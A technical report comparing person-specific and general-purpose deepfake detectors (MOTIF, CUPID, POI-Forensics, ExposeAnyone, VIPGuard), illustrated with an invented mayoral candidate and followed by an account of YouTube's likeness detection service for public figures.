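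*Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection* (Cozzolino, Pianese and colleagues, 2022) added sound to this approach with a detector called POI-Forensics. It uses one encoder for the face and another for the voice, and compares each three-second segment of a questioned video with the closest segment in the reference set. This produces a face score, a voice score and a joint score. The system uses the lowest of the three, so a real voice can't make up for a fake face.

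In June 2026, Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues introduced CUPID, which examines skin texture rather than movement. It uses a 3D face model to flatten the skin texture of each face into an image where the nose is always in the same place, whichever way the person was facing. During training, the software hides half of each flattened face, and the network learns to fill in the missing half and to group images of the same person. CUPID analyzes only ten frames of a questioned video and takes about 0.16 seconds, 32 times faster than POI-Forensics. It can also map which parts of the face differ most from the reference set, which could help a reviewer check whether a low score comes from the mouth, the edge of the face or something irrelevant.

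### How MOTIF compares two clips

*MOTIF* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, October 2026) returned to 3D coefficients. It outscored ID-Reveal and POI-Forensics throughout its tests and overtook the general-purpose detectors under heavy compression.

For each frame, MOTIF computes 150 coefficients: 80 for the shape of the face, 64 for expression, 3 for the angle of the head and 3 for its position. It groups the frames into three-second clips of 75 frames, each overlapping the next by half. An encoder turns the resulting 75 × 150 grid into an embedding of 192 numbers. A second encoder does the same for the mouth. It tracks 968 points on the lips and subtracts their average position over the clip, which keeps the lips' movement but removes their resting shape.

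The encoders learn from VoxCeleb2, a collection of interviews with about 6,000 people. Each training batch has 64 clips: two clips from each of four videos, for each of eight people. For a clip *a* and another clip *j* of the same person, the contrastive loss is

loss = −log [ exp(s(a, j) / 0.1) / Σₘ exp(s(a, m) / 0.1) ]

Here *s* is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and *m* runs over the other clips in the batch. Suppose there are only two others, one of the same person with a similarity of 0.8 and one of a stranger with a similarity of 0.7. The loss is 0.31. If training lowers the stranger's similarity to 0.3, the loss drops to 0.007. Dividing the similarities by 0.1 magnifies small differences, so the encoder has to separate people who look alike.

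Most same-person pairs come from different videos, because otherwise the encoder could reduce the loss by recognising a studio's lighting or a camera angle. The training data contains no fakes.

At enrolment, MOTIF stores an embedding for every clip in the politician's reference set. It then adjusts for how much her genuine clips vary, a step called whitening. Suppose her embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.20 in one direction, perhaps because of lighting, and only 0.02 in another. A new clip that differs from a reference clip by 0.06 in both directions is unremarkable in the first and suspicious in the second. Whitening divides each difference by the standard deviation in that direction, giving 0.3 and 3. To do this, MOTIF multiplies each embedding by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference embeddings. It then rescales the result to length 1.

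The raw score *S* of a questioned video is the highest cosine similarity between any of its whitened clips and any whitened reference clip. MOTIF then converts it to

z = (S − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores that the politician's own genuine videos receive. It does this separately for the whole face and for the mouth, and averages the two.

### Enrolling an invented politician

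Joan Pickett is an invented candidate for mayor. Her staff enrol ten genuine 30-second videos of her. Each video contains 19 overlapping three-second clips, so the reference set has 190 embeddings from each encoder.

To find her μ and σ, the software scores each of her ten videos against the other nine. For the whole face, suppose the scores are 0.81, 0.77, 0.80, 0.83, 0.79, 0.80, 0.83, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.81. The mean, μ, is 0.80 and the standard deviation, σ, is 0.02. For the mouth, suppose μ is 0.70 and σ is 0.04.

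Four videos of her then turn up. A low *z* is suspicious, and her staff have decided to flag anything below −1.5.

| Video | Whole face: S | z | Mouth: S | z | Mean z | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine speech | 0.79 | −0.5 | 0.72 | +0.5 | 0.0 | Passes |
| Face swap | 0.68 | −6.0 | 0.60 | −2.5 | −4.25 | Flagged |
| Lip-sync fake | 0.80 | 0.0 | 0.60 | −2.5 | −1.25 | Passes (miss) |
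| Genuine interview, filmed from the side | 0.75 | −2.5 | 0.66 | −1.0 | −1.75 | Flagged (false alarm) |

The face swap shows why the system measures each person against her own variation. If Pickett's genuine videos had varied three times as much, with a σ of 0.06, a raw score of 0.68 would have been only two standard deviations below her average. But an estimate of σ from ten videos could easily be wrong by a quarter.

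The lip-sync fake gets through because averaging the two scores dilutes the evidence from the mouth. Affatato and colleagues write that a video must be consistent in both respects to count as authentic, but a plain average doesn't guarantee this. Using the lower score, as POI-Forensics does with its three, would have caught this fake, but it would also have made the false alarm on the side-on interview stronger.

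Splicing is a bigger problem. *S* is the best match between any two clips, so a video that opens with three genuine seconds of Pickett can get a high score even if the rest is fake. CUPID also uses the best match, while POI-Forensics averages over the segments, which makes it harder to fool this way. Pickett's staff could reduce the risk by cutting a video into shots and scoring each one separately.

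An official's staff can choose a detector's false alarm rate using only genuine footage of her. If the genuine scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 1.28 standard deviations below the mean flags 10% of them, the rate Cozzolino and colleagues aimed for in their tests of POI-Forensics. But the staff can't estimate from genuine footage alone how many fakes they will miss.

The published accuracies for CUPID and MOTIF depend on more information than this, because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best for each person after seeing that person's real and fake videos. When Affatato and colleagues used one threshold for everyone in a dataset, CUPID's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real videos and on fakes) fell from 88.3% to 83.0%.

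### Face shape or mannerisms?

Researchers often describe these systems as recognising how a person moves. ID-Reveal's second network existed for that purpose, but its designers never tested which coefficients the encoder relied on. Affatato and colleagues did this for MOTIF by retraining the whole-face encoder with different inputs and keeping everything else the same. They also compared coefficients that could change from frame to frame with coefficients averaged over the clip, which removes all movement. These are the average AUCs on three datasets:

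| Input | Averaged over the clip | Followed over time |
|---|---|---|
| Face shape only | 89.4% | 90.4% |
| Expression and head position only | 88.8% | 89.7% |
| Everything | 89.0% | 90.6% |

Face shape alone did almost as well as the full description. The average shape, with no movement, reached 89.4%, so tracking all the features over time added only 1.2 points. The detector therefore works much more like face recognition than like a check for a politician's mannerisms, such as a characteristic nod.

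Movement is still useful, though. Expression and head position did nearly as well without the shape coefficients, so the two groups seem to carry mostly the same information. Affatato and colleagues suspect that the software mixes them up. A face's shape should stay constant while someone talks, yet following the shape coefficients over time improved the AUC by a point. The software fits the model to each frame separately and can't always distinguish a wide mouth from a smile in a single frame, so some expression probably ends up in the shape coefficients, and some shape could end up in the expression coefficients.

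On reenactments in DeepSpeak, a dataset made with recent generators, average face shape by itself had an AUC of 87.6%. This is the hardest result to explain, because reenactments keep the target's appearance, which should make them hard to detect from face shape alone. The generators may slightly distort the face they are meant to preserve. If so, part of the detector's success depends on flaws in current software, and better generators could erode it.

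With the newer systems, a weak match could therefore reflect a change in how an official's face looks as well as a change in how they move. This doesn't apply to Agarwal's models or the Zelenskyy model, which used only correlations between movements.

### Checking a voice

The voice equivalent of these systems is speaker verification, which compares a recording with known recordings of the person supposedly speaking. *Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification* (2022) used it to detect fakes by running the voice half of POI-Forensics alone. The software converts speech into a spectrogram, which shows the sound's energy at each pitch over time, and the encoder turns this into an embedding. One variant added background noise to the training recordings to prepare the system for the conditions in which people record politicians.

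In 2025, Salvi, Negroni and colleagues, some of whom also worked on MOTIF, introduced a finer-grained method that compares phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words. It can check a speaker's "s" or "r" against the same sound in genuine recordings, which could help an analyst point to the part of a recording that seems wrong.

Detectors built around one person will probably find cloned voices harder to catch than swapped faces. A face swap unintentionally keeps the performer's movements, but a voice cloner is designed to copy the vocal traits that speaker verification measures. As clones improve, speaker verification should become less able to tell them from the real speaker, even if they still contain traces that a general-purpose audio detector could find.

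The Zelenskyy study is a small example of how fragile voice evidence can be. Its eight voice measurements caught 70% of the lip-sync clips when the threshold accepted 95% of genuine clips, but only 7% when it accepted 99.9%. At the looser setting, they also misidentified other world leaders as Zelenskyy 46% of the time. Modern speaker encoders are better than these coarse measurements, but a campaign that wants almost no false alarms will still have to accept more misses.

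### A language model that learns one face

VIPGuard checks still images and explains its verdicts in words. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Guard Me If You Know Me*, built it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that accepts pictures. They first trained the model to describe faces, using about 30,000 images labelled with features such as face shape and skin condition. They then showed it pairs of faces from the same person, pairs from different people and pairs in which one face was forged, along with similarity scores from ordinary face-recognition software. The model learned to judge whether the faces matched and to give reasons, imitating explanations written by Google's Gemini.

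In the final stage, they froze the model and trained only a small block of numbers, called a VIP token, for each protected person. The token replaces a reference photograph. Adding another politician means training a new token without changing the large model.

The main appeal is the explanations. An official told that the bags under the eyes are too pronounced could check this against a real photograph. But even a plausible explanation may not be the reason for the verdict, because the model learned to write explanations by copying another model's.

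Unlike MOTIF and CUPID, VIPGuard was trained on images that included fakes, made with the programs SimSwap and Arc2Face. Both programs are also among the 14 generation methods in the test set, so the other 12 are a fairer test of how VIPGuard would handle an unfamiliar generator.

That test set, VIPBench, has 80,080 images of 22 people, but only 440 of the images (about 0.5%) are genuine, 20 for each person. The benchmark can measure missed fakes very precisely, but a single false alarm changes the false alarm rate for that person by five percentage points.

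### Footage, settings and altered mouths

The amount of material that a protected person has to supply has fallen from hours to minutes:

| System | Genuine material per person | Is a model or token trained for that person? |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 2.2 to 12.5 hours of usable video | Yes |
| Zelenskyy model | 8.4 hours; at least 8 advised | Yes |
| POI-Forensics | At least ten videos of about 30 seconds | No |
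| CUPID | Ten videos, ten frames from each | No |
| VIPGuard | 20 to 40 photographs, plus 20 for testing | Yes, a token |

Affatato and colleagues do not state how many reference videos MOTIF used, but it may need more than Pickett's ten. A covariance matrix for embeddings of 192 numbers cannot be inverted if it is computed from only 190 clips, so whitening would require more footage or a numerical workaround.

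CUPID benefits more from a variety of reference videos than from more frames of the same ones. Using ten reference videos instead of one, with a single frame from each, raised its AUC by 11 points on FakeAVCeleb, a dataset of celebrity deepfakes, and by 7 points on DeepSpeak. Taking more frames from the same videos made almost no difference. A candidate with ten clips from ten different events is therefore better protected than one with an hour of council meetings filmed from the same angle.

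Varied reference videos are also the best available way to handle Obama's interviews. A reference set should include speeches, interviews, poor lighting and different camera angles, and the staff should update it when the politician grows a beard, loses weight or starts wearing heavy glasses. But the more a person's genuine videos vary, the larger σ becomes, and the further a fake can stray before its *z* looks unusual. Agarwal suggested separate models for separate settings as one way to avoid this, but someone then has to decide which setting a new video belongs to.

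The encoder's training data may matter too. On KoDF, a dataset of Korean speakers, CUPID had an AUC of 79%, compared with 83% for POI-Forensics. Affatato and colleagues suggest that CUPID did worse because its training set, VoxCeleb2, contains few Korean people. That can't be the whole explanation, because POI-Forensics and MOTIF were also trained on VoxCeleb2, and MOTIF reached about 95% on KoDF. CUPID's reliance on skin texture may have made it more sensitive to the imbalance.

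All the video systems need a face the software can track. Agarwal found that the facial measurements became unreliable when a politician kept looking away from the camera, and a close-up would hide the arms that the Zelenskyy model depended on. If a fake is a cloned voice over a still photograph, MOTIF and CUPID have nothing useful to compare, because neither uses sound. POI-Forensics could at least check the voice.

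Lip-sync fakes are a more fundamental problem, because most of the picture is real footage of the politician. CUPID's tests excluded them for this reason. MOTIF's whole-face encoder had an AUC of 58.3% on the lip-sync fakes in FakeAVCeleb, and adding the mouth encoder raised this to only 67.4%.

Yet on KoDF's lip-sync fakes, made with the same program, the whole-face encoder alone reached 96.4%. Image quality may partly explain this, since KoDF's videos are full high definition and FakeAVCeleb's are only 224 pixels across. If so, MOTIF would do worst on the small, blurry copies of lip-sync fakes that circulate on social media.

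Affatato and colleagues also report two different average AUCs for MOTIF without explaining the difference. The average is 93.1% where they compare versions of the system, but 90.8% where they compare the finished system with its rivals. On FakeAVCeleb's lip-sync fakes, the corresponding figures are 67.4% and 63.7%.

To detect lip-sync fakes, Agarwal looked at the ears, which move slightly when the jaw does. In a genuine video, their movements therefore follow the speech. If a forger changes only the mouth, the ears still move with the original words.

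## Accuracy of the two kinds of detector on the same videos

Each research team picks its own videos, so scores from separate tests are hard to compare. Affatato and colleagues made the most direct comparison by running MOTIF and six other detectors on the same four datasets. Of those six, two are person-specific (ID-Reveal and POI-Forensics) and four are general-purpose (LipForensics, RealForensics, FTCN and a model by Seferbekov that won a detection contest run by Facebook).

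The researchers tested every video in its original form and again after heavy compression, to imitate what platforms do to uploads. They compressed the videos by re-encoding them in H.264, a common format, at a setting of 40. The scale runs from 0 to 51, higher numbers mean a worse picture, and the usual default is 23. They calculated an AUC for each person, averaged these within each dataset, and then averaged the results across the four datasets.

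| Detector | Kind | Original videos | Compressed videos | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipForensics | General-purpose | 95.2% | 70.4% | 24.8 |
| RealForensics | General-purpose | 91.4% | 69.6% | 21.8 |
| MOTIF | Person-specific | 90.8% | 86.2% | 4.6 |
| FTCN | General-purpose | 88.9% | 60.6% | 28.3 |
| Seferbekov | General-purpose | 85.0% | 61.7% | 23.3 |
| ID-Reveal | Person-specific | 80.1% | 77.0% | 3.1 |
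| POI-Forensics | Person-specific | 75.7% | 74.6% | 1.1 |

LipForensics did best on the original videos. After compression, MOTIF led by 9 points, and even the two older person-specific detectors had higher averages than any general-purpose one.

### Why compression changes the order

Compression discards fine texture, which general-purpose detectors rely on for much of their evidence. MOTIF measures the geometry of the face, such as the width of the jaw and the movement of the lips, which is still roughly visible in a blurry copy of a speech. Cozzolino and colleagues saw the same weakness in 2020, when the contest-winning model did no better than guessing on compressed reenactments. In the 2026 test, that model's AUC on such videos was 50% on one dataset and 54% on another.

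The averages overstate how well the older person-specific detectors work, though. DF-TIMIT, a 2018 set of face swaps with only 32 people, counts for a quarter of each average, and both detectors do well on it even after compression. On the other three datasets, ID-Reveal, POI-Forensics and LipForensics all average about 70% after compression, while MOTIF averages 82%.

How much accuracy general-purpose detectors lose to compression also depends on which detectors the researchers choose. *Celeb-DF++* (2025), another benchmark, reports an average loss of only 7.5% on whole videos at a harsher compression setting of 45. At least one of its detectors was already close to guessing before compression, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

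### Results by kind of fake

MOTIF's lead after compression comes mainly from face swaps. This table compares its AUC with that of LipForensics:

| Kind of fake | Dataset | MOTIF, original | LipForensics, original | MOTIF, compressed | LipForensics, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | DF-TIMIT | 100.0% | 97.9% | 100.0% | 73.3% |
| Face swap | FakeAVCeleb | 90.8% | 96.5% | 86.7% | 80.4% |
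| Face swap | DeepSpeak | 99.4% | 84.1% | 98.8% | 60.8% |
| Face swap | KoDF | 96.9% | 88.7% | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| Face swap with lip-sync | FakeAVCeleb | 92.8% | 96.1% | 88.9% | 59.0% |
| Reenactment | DeepSpeak | 88.0% | 93.7% | 76.5% | 48.1% |
| Reenactment | KoDF | 89.7% | 91.2% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| Lip-sync | FakeAVCeleb | 63.7% | 95.7% | 60.5% | 59.1% |
| Lip-sync | DeepSpeak | 87.3% | 97.8% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
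| Lip-sync | KoDF | 97.2% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 96.7% |

MOTIF does worst on FakeAVCeleb's lip-sync fakes. Given one of these and a genuine video of the same person, it would rate the genuine one as more suspicious 36% of the time, compared with 4% for LipForensics. MOTIF looks for signs that a video shows a different person, but most of a lip-sync fake shows the real person. LipForensics looks for unnatural mouth movements, whoever is speaking.

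This is a serious gap for elections, because a forger can take real footage of a politician at an event and change what she says. When these fakes are compressed, neither MOTIF nor LipForensics is much use on FakeAVCeleb, and LipForensics stays slightly ahead on the other two datasets. RealForensics did better than both on DeepSpeak's compressed lip-sync fakes, with 83.5%.

MOTIF's face-swap scores may also overstate how well it would protect a politician. Affatato and colleagues describe a face swap as changing a person's appearance but keeping their movements. That is true of the performer whose face is replaced, but a politician whose face is added to the video would look roughly right and move wrongly. The researchers don't state which of the two people supplied the reference set, and if it was the performer, MOTIF only had to detect that the face belonged to someone else.

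### Newer general-purpose detectors

The general-purpose detectors in this comparison date from 2020 to 2022, while MOTIF dates from 2026. Affatato and colleagues chose the general-purpose detectors because anyone can download the trained versions and because their training data does not overlap with the test videos.

*ExposeAnyone* (Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik, 2026) compared another person-specific detector, also called ExposeAnyone, with 20 others, including general-purpose ones from 2025. The detector learns how a particular person's face moves with their speech. It uses a diffusion model trained on 445 hours of video to predict facial expressions from sound, plus a small add-on trained for each protected person. Training the add-on takes about 15 minutes with eight videos.

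To check a clip, the software adds random noise to the measured expressions. The model estimates that noise twice, once with the person's add-on and once without it:

score = error with the add-on / error without it

Suppose the error without the add-on is 0.20. If the add-on reduces it to 0.18, the score is 0.9, which suggests the person is genuine. If the add-on raises it to 0.22, the score is 1.1 and the clip is suspicious. Dividing one error by the other keeps the score from depending too much on what the person is saying, since some speech is harder to predict.

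ExposeAnyone had an average AUC of 95.2% on four datasets, two of which were also in MOTIF's test. The best general-purpose detector, DFD-FCG from 2025, averaged 91.0%. At least one general-purpose detector beat ExposeAnyone on each dataset, but the general-purpose detectors were less consistent. DFD-FCG scored 97.4% on KoDF but 77.6% on IDForge, while ExposeAnyone never fell below 92%. Consistency is valuable to an election office because it cannot know in advance which general-purpose detector will work well on the next fake.

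LipForensics averaged 88.9% in the same test, only two points behind DFD-FCG. The age of the detectors compared with MOTIF therefore probably made little difference, at least on academic datasets. Neither study included commercial detectors, some of which did much better than academic ones on the Purdue images.

Newer general-purpose detectors are not necessarily sturdier. Under severe compression, AltFreezing, from 2023, lost 36.7 points, while ExposeAnyone lost 2.0. Shiohara and colleagues also tested five levels of damage, averaging the results over seven kinds, including compression and blur. AltFreezing and LipForensics were slightly ahead of ExposeAnyone on undamaged videos but fell behind at the mildest level. This suggests that even mild damage can give a person-specific detector the advantage.

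The gap between the two kinds of detector was widest on videos from Sora 2, a generator that OpenAI released in 2025. Shiohara and colleagues made fakes of three people who had allowed the public to generate videos of them: the YouTuber iJustine, the businessman Mark Cuban and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Among detectors that use a reference set, ExposeAnyone had an average AUC of 94.4% and ID-Reveal 81.0%, but POI-Forensics did little better than guessing. The best detector without a reference set, B-Free, reached 71.3%, and LipForensics got 46.3%. However, each person had only 12 fakes and 12 genuine clips, and the genuine clips came from four videos.

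ExposeAnyone's main practical drawback is that it is slow. It takes about 46 seconds to check an eight-second clip, while the general-purpose detectors that its designers timed took less than four seconds.

### Sound, thresholds and test subjects

Affatato and colleagues ran POI-Forensics without its voice check, to match MOTIF, and it had an AUC of 66.7% on FakeAVCeleb. Omitting the voice check probably lowered that score, since many of the dataset's fakes have cloned voices. In *Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification*, the voice check alone reached 86% on a sample of FakeAVCeleb's cloned voices.

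Even with access to sound, POI-Forensics averaged only 77.1% in Shiohara and colleagues' test. But a voice check could still be a useful addition to MOTIF, because a forger who makes a politician appear to say something new usually has to clone her voice too.

The accuracy figures are less informative than the AUCs because choosing the best threshold for each person after the fact inflates every detector's accuracy. On DeepSpeak's lip-sync fakes, POI-Forensics had an AUC of 43.4%, worse than guessing, but a balanced accuracy of 59.9%.

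Shiohara and colleagues tried a more realistic method on KoDF, setting each person's threshold from eight genuine videos. With the threshold two standard deviations above the person's average score, ExposeAnyone was 90.9% accurate, compared with about 87% for both AltFreezing and DFD-FCG at a standard threshold of 0.5. At three standard deviations, ExposeAnyone's accuracy fell to 86.4%, so it was no longer more accurate than the other two.

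Most of the people in these datasets are not politicians. DF-TIMIT shows people reciting sentences in a controlled setting, DeepSpeak shows people talking to their webcams, and FakeAVCeleb shows celebrity interviews. None of this footage resembles video of a candidate shouting over a crowd or reading from notes in the rain.

KoDF also shows each person in only one setting and one set of clothes, so a person-specific detector could catch its face swaps by detecting the wrong background. Shiohara and colleagues left out the face swaps for this reason. MOTIF discards the background but records the position of the head relative to the camera, so the setting may still help it somewhat.

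MOTIF was at a disadvantage in one respect, because its designers removed the 500 celebrities in FakeAVCeleb from its training data, whereas POI-Forensics was trained on all of VoxCeleb2, from which those celebrities came.

### Comparisons from CUPID and VIPGuard

CUPID's results follow the same pattern as MOTIF's. Its average AUC on original videos was 89.3%, below LipForensics at 94.6%, but after compression CUPID had 86.1% and LipForensics 68.7%. The order was the same when Affatato and colleagues used a single threshold for everyone in a dataset. On compressed videos, CUPID's balanced accuracy was then 79.5%, compared with 64.1% for the best general-purpose detector.

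This agreement is weak confirmation because the same team used the same four datasets and four general-purpose detectors. The CUPID test also left out lip-sync fakes, where LipForensics has its clearest advantage. Even so, LipForensics stayed ahead on KoDF after compression, 83.2% to CUPID's 77.6%.

Lin and colleagues, a different team, built VIPGuard and tested it on still images. They compared it with eight general-purpose detectors and two older detectors that use reference photographs, DiffID and ICT-Ref. VIPGuard had the highest AUC for all 14 generation methods, with scores from 96.4% to 99.7% on face swaps and from 89.0% to 99.8% on wholly generated faces.

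Reference photographs alone do not guarantee good results. Effort, a general-purpose detector, beat both of the older reference-based detectors, DiffID and ICT-Ref, on all seven kinds of face swap. On images made with GPT-4o, DiffID scored 45% and ICT-Ref 59%, while RECCE, a general-purpose detector from 2022, scored 84%. But Effort did much worse on wholly generated faces, where its AUCs ranged from 50% to 83%, than on face swaps. VIPGuard was more consistent, as ExposeAnyone was on video.

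VIPGuard's advantage also depends on having enough photographs. When Lin and colleagues gave it only one genuine image per person and no personal token, its AUC on other datasets ranged from 71% to 90%. ICT-Ref beat it on one of the eight sets of fakes.

### Checking a video against itself

*Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (Norman and Farid, 2025) describes a method that falls between the two kinds of detector. It uses face recognition but needs no reference set, because it compares the face in each frame with the same face elsewhere in the video.

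The software first discards frames in which the head is turned too far or something covers the face. ArcFace, a face-recognition network, then converts the face in each remaining frame into 512 numbers. The software calculates the similarity between every pair of frames. A video with *N* usable frames has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so just under three minutes of video with 5,000 usable frames gives about 12.5 million similarities.

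In the genuine videos that Norman and Farid show, most of the similarities cluster around 0.9. In a face swap, the similarities may vary too much, perhaps because the software loses the likeness when the head moves, or too little, perhaps because it fails to reproduce complicated expressions. Nine statistics summarise the spread and shape of their distribution, and a classifier trained on genuine and fake videos uses these to classify a video as genuine or fake.

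When Norman and Farid trained and tested the classifier on the same kind of DeepSpeak face swap, it was 95% to 97% accurate. Its accuracy on lip-sync fakes was 97% after training on them and 81% after training only on face swaps. Accuracy on one kind of face swap fell from 96.6% with 5,000 frames of video to 89.5% with 500 frames, about 17 seconds.

Since the classifier learns from fakes, it has some of the weaknesses of a general-purpose detector. Shrinking the videos to a quarter of their resolution had little effect on accuracy, but cutting the bitrate (the amount of data per second) to three-quarters reduced accuracy to 71.6%. On Celeb-DF, an older dataset of celebrity fakes, accuracy was 48.3%. Retraining on Celeb-DF raised this to 99.1%, and a version trained on all the material was 94.9% accurate overall. Norman and Farid call the method resilient to compression, but this seems true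 only if the training data includes compressed videos.

They also tried the final version on five genuine videos and five fakes from YouTube. It classified nine correctly and missed a fake of Mark Zuckerberg. With only ten videos, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. They did not test fully generated videos from systems such as Sora or Veo, which may keep a face more consistent than face-swapping software does.

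### Political fakes that have circulated

No published study appears to have tested person-specific video detectors on a collection of political deepfakes from social media. The Purdue benchmark by Lin and colleagues includes such deepfakes but does not test person-specific detectors. The Zelenskyy study included only one real incident, the surrender video.

The closest equivalent is a test on voices. *Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification* tested detectors on 11,816 fake clips that other researchers had collected from public sources. The clips imitate 54 English speakers, including Richard Nixon. The voice half of POI-Forensics had an AUC of 91.9%, compared with 72.1% for the best of three general-purpose detectors.

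The gap might not be as wide today. The genuine clips average less than four seconds, and the reference set for each test included every other genuine clip of the speaker, so the detector may often have compared a clip with other parts of the same recording. General-purpose detectors have also improved. POI-Forensics had an equal error rate of 15%, while the newer MoLEx had 0.03% on what appears to be the same collection.

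A proper test on political video could start with the Purdue fakes. For each politician, researchers would need a varied reference set recorded before the fake appeared, and genuine test videos from other events, downloaded from the same platforms as the fakes so that the compression is similar. The 32 genuine videos in the Purdue set are too few, since even a detector that raised no false alarms on 300 genuine videos could still have an underlying false alarm rate of about 1%.

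The researchers should set each threshold using only genuine footage, before they look at the fakes. They should run current commercial detectors on the same files, with sound. Lip-sync fakes need extra care because the footage the forger altered may be in the reference set and could make the fake look like a good match. Scoring these fakes with and without that footage in the set would show how much it affects the results.

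The test should also include fakes of people who are not enrolled and fakes that show no recognisable person. Dropping these files because a person-specific detector could not score them would remove the cases where a general-purpose detector is most useful.

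## Searching platforms for the faces and voices of enrolled people

The person-specific detectors in those tests look for signs that a video shows someone other than the politician. Likeness detection, which YouTube and TikTok now offer to public figures, instead searches uploads for faces that match an enrolled person. The more a fake looks like that person, the easier it should be to find, but the search will also return their real speeches.

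### One candidate enrols with YouTube

Suppose that Joan Pickett, the invented candidate for mayor, wants YouTube to look for fakes of her. According to YouTube's help pages as of June 2026, she must be over 18 and own or manage a channel. She starts in YouTube Studio, the site where people run their channels, by agreeing to let the company use "biometric technology" to search for her. She then submits a picture of a government-issued ID and a short video of her face. This check, which can take up to five days, is meant to stop anyone else from enrolling as her. A campaign that shares one Google account can get stuck at this step, because the account becomes tied to the first team member who verified a name for payments.

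YouTube's software turns the video of her face into a template, which is a mathematical representation of the face and not a stored photograph (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). It also uses images of her face from videos she has uploaded, which could favour candidates who already post a lot. A wider variety of videos may make the template more accurate, as it did for CUPID.

The software scans each new upload once and compares the faces in it with the templates of everyone enrolled. It does not search older videos, so Pickett has to enrol before a fake appears. Under these rules, a candidate who applied on the evening the Connolly video appeared could still have been waiting for approval on election day. Even if she had been approved sooner, the scan would have skipped the video because it was already on the site, and she would have had to report it by hand.

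Possible matches appear in a list, which Pickett can filter by views or channel size. For each video, she can ask YouTube to remove it under the site's privacy rules, file a copyright request if it reuses her footage, or archive it, which leaves it online. Managers and editors of her channel can do all this for her without another identity check, so a press officer may make most of the decisions.

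One channel can enrol several people if each consents and passes the ID check. A broadcaster such as RTÉ could therefore enrol its presenters, which would help with fake news bulletins like the Connolly video.

### Matching a face and spotting a fake

A template can help to show that the woman in a video looks like Pickett, but not whether the video is synthetic, because a genuine interview would match too. YouTube warns enrolled people that their lists may include real footage, such as clips of their own videos on other people's channels, and that they can't have this footage removed under its privacy rules. The help pages describe the results as videos in which a face "may be altered or AI-generated", but don't explain how the software judges this.

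A search for someone's face can also return genuine footage, which is a bigger problem for politicians than for most YouTubers. News channels, parties, opponents and people in the crowd all post real clips of a candidate for mayor. If the software is poor at telling synthetic faces from real ones, the results could include a single fake among hundreds of real clips. Filtering by views would find fakes that had already spread but miss new ones, which have no views yet.

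A face search should cope better with lip-sync fakes than MOTIF did, though, because they contain real footage of the person's face. Someone then has to recognize that the person never said those words. Pickett is unusually well placed to do so because she knows whether she announced her resignation, which is information that no detector has. But she also has a stake in the answer, so YouTube can't rely on her word alone.

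### From a few creators to every adult

YouTube developed the service with Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors and athletes, and tested it with popular YouTubers such as MrBeast. Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) reported in September that the service would open to the YouTube Partner Program, whose members earn money from their videos. The first members got access on 21 October 2025, the day the Connolly video appeared. The rest were due to get it by January, according to MacRumors (2025). Digital Watch's *AI deepfakes detection expands on YouTube for politicians and journalists* reports that the programme has around four million members.

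YouTube then extended its deepfake detection tool to officials, candidates and journalists in a pilot that began on 10 March 2026. It would not say who was taking part, even when reporters asked specifically about President Trump, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*. It also did not disclose how many people were in the pilot or which countries they came from, Rijo notes.

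In April YouTube opened the service to celebrities and their agents. *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026) says that they don't need their own channel. In May the company opened it to all users over 18, a rollout that Social Media Today expected to take a few weeks. A town council candidate therefore no longer needs an invitation, although the service is not available in every country.

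### Spoken and singing voices

Until autumn 2026, YouTube described the search as covering faces only. People had to look for clones of their own voices themselves, but could report any they found through the ordinary privacy complaint form.

At an event in late September, YouTube said it would add speaking voices to its likeness detection later in the year. Stout, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, reports that the purpose is to make matches more accurate. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, calls the voice check an additional layer. These descriptions suggest that the software will use voices as further evidence in videos where it has already found a possible face, and will not search for voices alone.

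The difference would matter for election fakes like the recordings of Michal Šimečka. If somebody laid a clone of Pickett's voice over a photograph of her, the photograph might produce a match, but a map of the city would leave no face to find. A voice check could make the search worse if YouTube required both face and voice to match, because the search would then miss a good face swap with a poor impression of her voice.

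On 4 December 2026 YouTube began rolling out a different tool that detects AI-generated imitations of singing voices. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, describes it as a tool for artists and their representatives, who can request removal of a matching song or leave it up. They cannot yet earn money from the songs it finds, according to Flynn (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*. The tool does not help Pickett unless she is also a recording artist.

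### Removal requests and blocked videos

When Pickett asks YouTube to remove a video, staff reviewing her request may see a frame from her enrolment video to help them recognise her. They consider whether the fake is realistic, whether it carries an AI label and whether she is uniquely identifiable, according to Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators*. Under YouTube's rules, however, labelling a video does not give the uploader permission to use another person's likeness.

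Under YouTube's privacy guidelines, the uploader first gets a chance to delete the video, trim it or blur part of it. YouTube reviews the complaint only if the possible violation remains.

A match can also lead to a likeness claim, which can block a video completely. In August 2026, YouTube announced that it would list these claims in the same menu as copyright claims and that uploaders could dispute them on four grounds. Rijo (2026) describes the four grounds in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*. The examples here are invented.

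| Ground for the dispute | What the uploader has to argue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | The person gave documented permission | Pickett's party made the video with her signed approval |
| Parody, satire or public interest | The likeness serves comedy, criticism or news | A comedian shows Pickett opening a bridge that stops halfway across the river |
| Not altered or made with AI | The recording is authentic and unedited | A voter filmed Pickett losing her temper |
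| Person does not appear | The face or voice belongs to someone else | The woman in the video is Pickett's sister |

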